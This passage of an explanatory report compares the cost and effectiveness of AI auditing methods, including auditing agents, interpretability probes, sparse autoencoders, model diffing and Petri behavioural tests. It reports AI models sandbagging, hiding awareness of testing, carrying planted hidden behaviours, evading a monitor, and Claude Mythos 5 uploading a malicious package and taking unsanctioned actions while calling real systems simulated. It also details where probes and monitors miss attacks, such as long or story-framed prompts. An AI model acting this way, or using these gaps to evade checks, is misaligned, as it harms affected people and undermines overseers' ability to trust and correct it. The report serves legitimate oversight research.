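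Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about a fictional AI that had it. Many of the models then confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained them to imitate evasive answers, and a tougher one also penalised confessions.

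The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. They give the budget in tokens, not dollars, but at an assumed $5 per million tokens, the agent's writing would cost about 13 cents a run, or about $1,500 for all 11,648 runs. Reading the tools' output and running the Llama models would cost extra.

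| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Makes the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
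| The same three without a helper | | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies 50 test conversations that another agent held in advance | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. It accounts for nearly all the improvement, since the agent did no better than chat when it had to write the prompts itself. None of the top three tools needs activations, but all three require control over the raw text the model receives. A chat window doesn't offer that control, so an auditor may still have to ask the developer for it.

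The agent also tried five internal tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words. On the easiest models, which had trained on documents and only imitated evasive answers, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Without honesty steering, the average for the other four was about 51%. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models.

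The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had trained on conversations and imitated evasive answers, and they made the agent slightly worse on models that the researchers had penalised for confessing. The cheap tools did little better on the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with penalties for confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group.

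Internal tools can help in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion, each used with a helper.

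Low-compute tools had a clearer advantage on the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped, but user sampling, in which the agent makes the model write users' messages, identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies.

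### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed relevant evidence when tested alone but didn't make the agent more successful. Often the agent didn't use a tool it had. For example, it never called plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering made models produce false confessions of misconduct, and the agent followed these leads. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often. It found deference to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but its score on finding information withheld to protect animals fell from 60 to 37.

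The agent also had trouble turning a clue into a hypothesis. On the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE identified features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

A better investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest agent available in late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may narrow the gap. The setup may also have put internal tools at a disadvantage. The SAE, the oracle and the logit lens all used activations from 50 generic prompts, which might not trigger a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. An auditor with a specific suspicion could choose prompts more likely to trigger it.

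The internal tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers developed several stages of filtering for the SAE and the oracle. Training the oracle would cost only about $270 for a model of this size, by the earlier estimate, but an auditor with a new frontier model would also have to budget for the engineering work.

The scoring does not penalize wrong guesses, so an agent could make nine of them and one correct one and still succeed. Sixteen runs produce up to 160 guesses, and a real auditor, who has no answer key, has to work out which of them are true.

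### Models that hide their abilities

False accusations did count in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on tests than it could. One team trained five models. Some underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, while the others performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging.

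After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompting and linear probes, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging. Reading the answers didn't help much, because another team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked genuine.

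The probes were more effective than the behavioural tests. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But unusual behaviour in honest models also triggered the probes, and the investigators found the results hard to calibrate and explain, so they couldn't tell when to trust them.

The investigators could then train the models for a further 80 person-hours. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. One pass over a 1,000-token example would take about a second on one H100. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The investigators finished with two of five correct.

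The two phases took 240 person-hours, or about $30,000 at the $125 an hour assumed earlier. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the investigators knew the answers. They thought the method had some promise but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result. For now, they recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging through training, which doesn't require detecting it first.

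### Concealment and unstated awareness of testing

Anthropic has tried internal methods on its own models before release. It experimented with activation oracles and attribution graphs, among other techniques, in its review of Claude Opus 4.6. Its work on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it described in April 2026, provides more specific examples.

*Section 4b*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview documentation, describes several examples of what internal checks find. In one, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials while features labelled as security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active. In another, it got around a permission restriction while features for evasion and concealment were active. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same site, describes earlier versions of the model covering up wrongdoing. Features for hidden access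 and malware became active as one version exploited a trick it called "sneaky".

A reader of the transcripts could already see what the model did, and in the last case the word the model used was a strong hint. The features add evidence about how the model represented its actions. An active concealment feature makes an innocent mistake less likely. But a feature labelled "unsafe code" might be active because the model is processing unsafe code, whatever its intent. To tell these explanations apart, auditors would need to compare the case with authorised security work, or suppress the feature and check whether the behaviour changes.

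One feature is numbered 1,655,515, so the dictionary probably has at least 1.66 million features. By the earlier formulas, training a dictionary that size for one layer of the large reference model on 10 billion tokens would cost about $6,700, and collecting the activations would add up to $13,200. Even a small audit's budget could cover this, provided the auditor knows which layer to choose.

The internal methods also found signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was in a test, without saying so in its text. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, these signs appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

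How much this could distort the test results depends on which transcripts are affected. Suppose the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and normally otherwise. If its suspicions were spread evenly across scenarios, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% would mean a real rate of only about 1.4%. But scenarios designed to tempt a model into serious harm may look the most artificial. If the 29% of transcripts affected included all of those scenarios, the tests could miss the worst behaviour completely.

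The figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behavior, and the methods behind it produce errors. But an auditor who knew about it could rewrite the most suspicious-looking tests, which the answers alone wouldn't identify, and run them again.

Time may limit internal checks more than money does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic held before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviours only afterwards, while monitoring that use. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for one layer of the large reference model within 24 hours would occupy about 280 H100s, so a review this short needs tools that already exist.

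### Did Claude Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret data from a target machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic found all four incidents by searching transcripts. Its final search covered 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

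In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic initially accepted this explanation, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later examined whether the model's internal state matched what it wrote.

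The researchers applied NLAs, which describe activations in words, to 234 actions where the model's reasoning had called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool measured how closely an activation resembled those that usually precede a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored slightly higher when the model was calling its environment simulated, at 11.6% of positions compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

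Both results are consistent with a model having doubts it didn't write down. But NLAs can produce false details, and the 19% is hard to interpret because the review doesn't report how often they would label a simulated environment as real.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. They found stable signals of this in 103 (about 4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so NLA output that described it as building a justification may only have summarised the text.

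A similar test on an unreleased research model had a better control. The model often said it wouldn't attack real targets, then continued with its task anyway. The NLAs gave a stable sign of excuse-making in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This difference makes the signal more believable, though it appeared in only ten answers.

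Behavioural experiments provided stronger evidence about Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies recognised 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly showed this recognition for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of runs it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This is fairly direct evidence that the model's stated belief didn't determine its actions, and the researchers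 obtained it without reading any activations.

Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about edited transcripts and internal methods, and regards the internal results for Mythos 5 as weak support for the other evidence.

Anthropic doesn't publish the cost of these analyses. If Mythos 5 were the size of the large reference model and its 2,430 answers averaged 200 tokens, describing every token five times would cost about $1,600 at the assumed chip speed, on top of the $20,000 estimated earlier for training the NLA. Rerunning the model 1,000 times from a 100,000-token transcript would cost about $200, plus a little for generating new text. The behavioural experiments probably used much less compute, though people had to spend time designing them and checking the graders.

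A separate incident allows a rough comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at AISI. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated Mythos 5 from outside Anthropic by running simulated replications, reading its written reasoning and questioning the model directly (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

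They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic found much the same pattern, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, whose internals an outside investigator could rarely see.

### Are internal checks worth the extra cost?

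The evidence favours cheaper methods for finding unknown problems. Agents with good prompting tools did best in AuditBench, and searches of transcripts uncovered the real incidents. The $211,000 needed to train modest dictionaries for the large reference model could instead pay for the text that agents write in about 1.7 million AuditBench-style investigations. Nobody would need that many, and rerunning an agent that missed a behaviour won't necessarily find it. But an auditor could try many different agents and prompts for less than the dictionaries would cost.

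Tests that use little compute can also fail in ways that take little compute to fix. When Anthropic tested one of its text-based monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. Hiding that reasoning from the monitor raised the rate to about 50%.

Training records can explain things about a model that its answers and activations don't. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure on impossible tasks, but released a version without them because staff found it more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. A checkpoint trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, though Anthropic didn't find a single root cause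 of the bias. An outside auditor could hardly afford to train another version of a frontier model, but with permission could read the developer's records using little compute.

Internal checks are easier to justify when a model's text is uninformative. A sandbagger that has learned to imitate a weaker model may write nothing suspicious, and neither may a model that suspects a test without saying so. The probes did give the investigators a real lead on sandbagging. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, which strengthens the case for reading activations.

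But activations may not be informative enough either. In the cases above, internal evidence raised questions or supported a conclusion that other evidence already suggested, but it never settled a dispute alone. An auditor can justify the compute it requires when two explanations of the same behaviour would lead to different decisions, as with Mythos 5, but should expect to need other evidence too.

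### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

In all three auditing games, researchers planted the flaws, which could make internal tools look better or worse than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit. They trained each one briefly on a narrow behaviour, and Minder and colleagues had found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops over months of varied training may be more spread out.

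The prompting tools may have an unfair advantage too. Text completion did best on models that had trained on documents describing their flaws, and such a model can repeat those descriptions when it is made to continue raw text. A developer is unlikely to have trained a commercial model on thousands of documents about a flaw that nobody knows it has. The results for models trained on conversations may be a better guide to commercial models, and the gains from every tool were much smaller there.

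Taylor and colleagues think their game could make sandbagging either harder or easier to catch than it would be in practice. They trained models to underperform directly, so the models didn't need to write out a plan that a monitor might have noticed. That could make them harder to catch than a model that reasons its way to sandbagging. On the other hand, a password-locked model may show its hidden ability after less training than a model with a goal of its own would.

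The Mythos 5 incident also differs from the games in what the testers needed to find. Auditors in AuditBench had to identify a behaviour that fits in one sentence. Anthropic already knew that its models sometimes reasoned in biased ways or acted recklessly, and had described milder cases in earlier system cards. Its pre-release tests didn't show how severe these tendencies could become in a long, impossible task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

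The length of a transcript itself affected model behavior. When Anthropic replayed the transcript and reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether its environment was real, twice what the AuditBench agent could write in a whole investigation. An auditor examining short conversations, with or without activations, could easily miss a problem that builds up over many turns.

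Researchers can get closer to natural flaws by recreating the conditions that produce them. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, even though it hadn't been trained on examples of that attack, while none of the eight production models tested did so in any run. An auditing game using models like this one would be a fairer test of whether internal tools can find flaws that ordinary training produces by accident.

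## Which cheap checks could screen a model first?

A linear probe on the large reference model adds about one part in twenty million to the compute a run uses, so an auditor can apply it to every token. This makes it well suited to screening, which means running a low-compute test on everything to choose cases for a deep check. A deep check investigates the model's internals and takes far more compute. Auditors can also screen a model by comparing it with an earlier version, or by having AI agents test its behaviour. All of these screens miss things, and nobody can yet say how much they miss for deception, because researchers have few examples they are sure of.

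### What a linear probe costs

To train a probe, researchers collect texts labelled for some property, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. They then fit one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. For a token with activations x₁ to x_d, the finished probe calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

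where b is a learned constant. This takes one multiplication and one addition per activation. With a width of 16,384, that is about 33,000 operations per token, while running the large model takes 6.4×10^11. Over a billion tokens, the run costs $1,320 and the probe adds less than a hundredth of a cent. Even a thousand probes on each of the 100 layers would add only about half a percent.

These figures exclude the compute for running the model, on the assumption that someone is running it anyway, for instance to test its behaviour. An auditor who reruns old transcripts just to get the activations has to add that compute.

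Labels can cost far more than the compute. For 10,000 training examples of 500 tokens each, collecting the large model's activations would cost $6.60. Paying a person to spend one minute labelling each example would cost about $21,000 at the $125 an hour assumed earlier. A language model could label them instead, and reading them would cost about $15 at $3 per million tokens, but the probe would then learn that model's mistakes.

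### Probes for risky conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. Their training conversations were generated by GPT-4o, and the test data came from other sources, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

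At a 1% false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases a test flags), the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Probes used about a millionth of the compute of language models that performed comparably overall. The probes also improved when McKenzie and colleagues added as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted language model.

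Real traffic would be harder for this probe, because the researchers discarded ambiguous conversations and half of those they kept were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise about 23 false alarms for each real case it caught. The probe also only flags conversations where a mistake would matter, so someone still has to check whether the model misbehaved in them.

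Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested these probes on kinds of input that differed from the training data. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read and judged the text. The first probe averages its score over all the tokens. The second calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

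| Input | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
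| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a hundred suspicious tokens among 900,000 barely change the average. Looking only at the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms instead, because a longer text has more chances to contain an odd token. One such probe caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44% of the harmless long requests. Agent transcripts can be very long, so an auditor should test a probe on texts as long as those it will be used to screen.

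Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. In the large reference model, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 33 gigabytes, so two such prompts would nearly fill an H100's memory. The window probe gets similar results from short training examples. It is slightly more complicated than a linear probe, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that running it takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as running a language-model classifier.

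Each kind of probe was trained from 100 random starting points and only the best was kept, so a compute budget should count all 100 training runs. Choosing a better design helped much more than choosing a better starting point. No probe or language model was reliable against attackers who adapted to it. These probes read only the user's request, so they can't show whether the model itself is behaving badly.

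### Probes for deception

An auditor worried about the model's own conduct needs a probe for something like deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests such probes on AI agents that use tools under pressure. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents, meaning a falsified transcript would score higher than an honest one about 98% of the time. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

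These false-positive rates are per turn, and an agent's transcript can have many turns. If an auditor flagged a transcript whenever any turn exceeded the threshold, and errors were independent, a harmless 30-turn transcript would have a 45% chance of a false alarm at the 2% setting. A screen with a high AUROC can therefore still select far too many cases or miss most of the bad ones.

In this test, the researchers replayed the Gemini transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used that model's activations. This could help an auditor who has a closed model's transcripts but not its activations. But the second model receives only the transcript's text, so the replay wouldn't reveal an intention of the first model that left no trace there.

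Deception may also be too varied for a single probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The choice of layer and training data mattered much less. The best general-purpose probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those matches after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows the type in advance could get some of that gain. An auditor who doesn't know might run a dozen probes, which would add almost no compute but produce more false alarms.

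### Do dictionaries make better screens?

A probe built from a few recognisable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features might be less likely to learn an accidental pattern than one built from raw activations, but it would cost more. A modest SAE dictionary for one layer of the large model costs about $2,100 to train, plus up to $13,200 in model runs to collect the activations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 SAE features whose activations differed most between the two answers, then trained a probe on those features alone. They asked whether adding these probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods.

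With plenty of training data, the SAE probes did best in preliminary tests on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average final score. They didn't help when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some of the labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language, the SAE probes often did worse than a simple probe.

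Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got similar results in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks they hadn't been trained on. Fitting the training examples took about 20 SAE features rather than one, and those features did clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE lost information the task needed.

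Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later preference for methods that researchers can test on a concrete task. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on Claude's awareness of being tested, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

Newer research hasn't changed these conclusions much. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes scored 0.974 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best SAE scored about 0.88. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in another artificial test. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that outperforms older SAEs on one standard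 benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks.

Probes also have trouble with some kinds of unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests a linear probe and an SAE on new combinations of concepts that they had seen separately. As the task got harder, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88, and the SAE's fell to nearly 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because only the probe was trained on the right answers.

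The best remaining argument for using SAEs in an audit is that they can point to something nobody has labelled, whereas the probes in all these tests were given labelled examples of what to find. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have scored well by detecting the brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose flaws like this, so an SAE may not be worth the compute even for this purpose.

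### Examining only what changed

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to programmers reviewing the changes to a program instead of rereading all its code. An auditor who has already examined one version could focus on the differences in the next, without having to know in advance what to look for.

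The simplest method is to subtract one version's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the differences at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They then translated each average difference into words, and also added it to the newer version's activations while that version answered unrelated questions.

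In one of the researchers' examples, a model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words from its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers strengthened the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced "a cozy cat coffee" instead.

Researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5 the results of comparing activations in the original and altered versions of a model, and asked what the altered version had been trained to do. After asking the two versions five questions, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 altered models. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified most of the details of the training for only 30% of the models. Because the researchers had altered all 33 models,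 these rates don't measure how often the agent would report a change that never happened.

Running both versions of the large reference model on five tokens from each of 10,000 samples would cost about 13 cents, and the agent would cost more. The method also worked when Minder and colleagues compared the altered model with its base version, which had no chat training, so an auditor may not need the immediately preceding version.

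However, the traces seem to come from narrow training. Ordinary chat training left few or none, and training for a broader subject area left weaker ones. Mixing in even a tenth as much ordinary text made the traces much weaker. When there was as much ordinary text as narrow training data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Most commercial updates involve many kinds of training data, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that an update was harmless. A developer who wanted to hide a narrow change could also mix in ordinary text, though in some experiments the model then learned the change less well.

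A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It reads both versions' activations for the same token, produces one set of feature scores, and uses them to rebuild each version's activations. Each feature has a separate vector for each version. If a feature's vector is close to zero in one version, the feature belongs mainly to the other. By the earlier estimate, a crosscoder with 524,288 features for one layer of the large model would cost about $31,000.

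The main saving comes from having fewer features to investigate afterwards. If 1% of the 524,288 features belonged to only one version, the auditor would have about 5,200 to examine. One agent run per feature, at the $18 assumed earlier, would then cost about $94,000 in total instead of $9.4 million. The 1% is only illustrative, because the share of new features will vary from one update to the next.

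Standard crosscoders also work poorly when training alters only a narrow behaviour, according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026). Their version puts more weight on directions that differ between the models. On ten altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it found features that caused the new behaviour and did better than SAE-based methods, but it only matched methods that don't use a dictionary. It therefore makes sense to try the 13-cent comparison first.

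Minder and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that further training mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has. An auditor who examines only new features could therefore miss an old one that the model now uses dangerously. Comparing two versions can't reveal a flaw they share, so the first version still needs a full audit. After several updates, the auditor may also want to compare the latest version with the fully audited one, in case many small changes have added up.

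If a new model has no earlier version, an auditor may be able to compare it with a different model that somebody has already examined. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends the method to models with different designs by reserving some features for each model. The auditor would need activations from both models.

### Letting agents test the model

An auditor can screen a model's behaviour without access to its internals. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has an "auditor" model invent a scenario and hold a conversation with the model under test. The auditor model can pretend to be a user, simulate tool results, or go back and try a different approach. A third model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

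According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 starting scenarios, each with up to 30 turns, and rates transcripts from 1 to 10 on 38 qualities such as sycophancy and awareness of being tested. A full run typically takes a few hours. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* explains that the auditor model usually processes the most text because it rereads the whole conversation before each turn.

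Meridian Labs gives no price, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the auditor model and the tested model each write 500 tokens per turn. Over 30 turns, they would write 30,000 tokens and reread about 885,000. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, one conversation would cost about $3.20 including the scoring, and 170 conversations would cost about $550. Discounts for rereading the same text would lower this, while long reasoning by the auditor model would raise it.

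More specialised audits can cost less. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes agents that check a fine-tuned model for harmful training by examining the training data and talking to the model. An average audit took 24 turns and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 spent on fine-tuning.

Language models can also read existing transcripts. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a model that checked every action flagged 81.5% of unsafe runs and 11.8% of safe ones. It used about 48,000 tokens per run, or roughly 15 to 20 cents at the same prices. The false-positive rate comes from only eight flags in 68 safe runs, so the real rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

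Meridian Labs warns that the model scoring a behavioural screen isn't perfectly calibrated, so the difference between two models' scores is more informative than either score alone. The auditor model can also get stuck or run a poor test, in which case a low misbehaviour score is weak evidence that the tested model behaves well.

How often these tools find failures doesn't show how common those failures are in ordinary use. Anthropic advises caution with its own estimates because its researchers deliberately searched for failures and often adapted the scenarios to particular models. Another model might look safer only because nobody searched as hard for scenarios in which it fails.

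A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that checks whether the auditor model's actions are realistic, and rewrote scenarios that looked artificial. Anthropic expected these changes to reduce unspoken suspicion too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. The internal signs of suspicion in 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's test transcripts suggest the problem remains.

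### Why a deception screen's error rate is uncertain

To measure how often a screen is wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such cases are missing for deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Whether a response counts as strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers can't determine from the response alone.

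Smith, Chughtai and Nanda first point out that misleading behaviour may be only a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. They discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities. It evaded a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality by describing the other applicants more critically. The model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might just have picked up a habit of criticising some nationalities. The same uncertainty applies to the backdoored models in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, so a probe that detects their trigger may not detect a model that schemes.

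The second difficulty is role-play, because a model that thinks it is writing a story may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House after a security incident, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

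A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even when questioned. In the earlier test, where it played roles such as a Secret Service agent, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini when they told it to stop role-playing. They concluded that Gemini had probably accepted the new identity, so its claim to be Qwen was false but may not have been a lie.

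Doubtful labels can make a measured error rate almost meaningless. Suppose a probe flags 57 of 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but only 50 of the 100 involve real deception. It might have flagged all 50 of those or as few as 7, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

Among several remedies, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider looking for any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements include strategic lies and are easier to produce than strategic lies alone. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line spoken in character counts as false.

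Auditors could also use a model's written reasoning as the label when the model openly plans to deceive in it. Those labels are usually clear, but a probe tested on them might detect only the words of the plan. It could then fail on a model that deceives without writing down its plan, which is when auditors would need the probe most.

Researchers could also train a known belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. This gives them more control, but such training sometimes fails, so they have to check that the model adopted the belief. Checking is harder if they also teach the model to hide the belief. They could look for the belief's effects on other behaviour, as in an experiment where a model's secret belief about the user's gender changed its answers.

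A probe trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't rule this out, but they point out that researchers would still need real examples to show it. Without that evidence, a developer would have little reason to pause a release because of a probe's score.

The remaining remedy is to study models that take actions, since a model's actions can contradict what it says it believes. Natural cases have more possible explanations than laboratory ones, so Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend changing the situation and observing whether the behaviour changes too. Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 did this with edited transcripts, but it didn't establish whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

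Researchers would need many investigations like that one to test a probe. A probe that caught every one of 30 confirmed cases could still plausibly miss up to about 10% of similar cases, and a larger share of any kind not included in the 30.

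## How should an audit decide where to spend its expensive checks?

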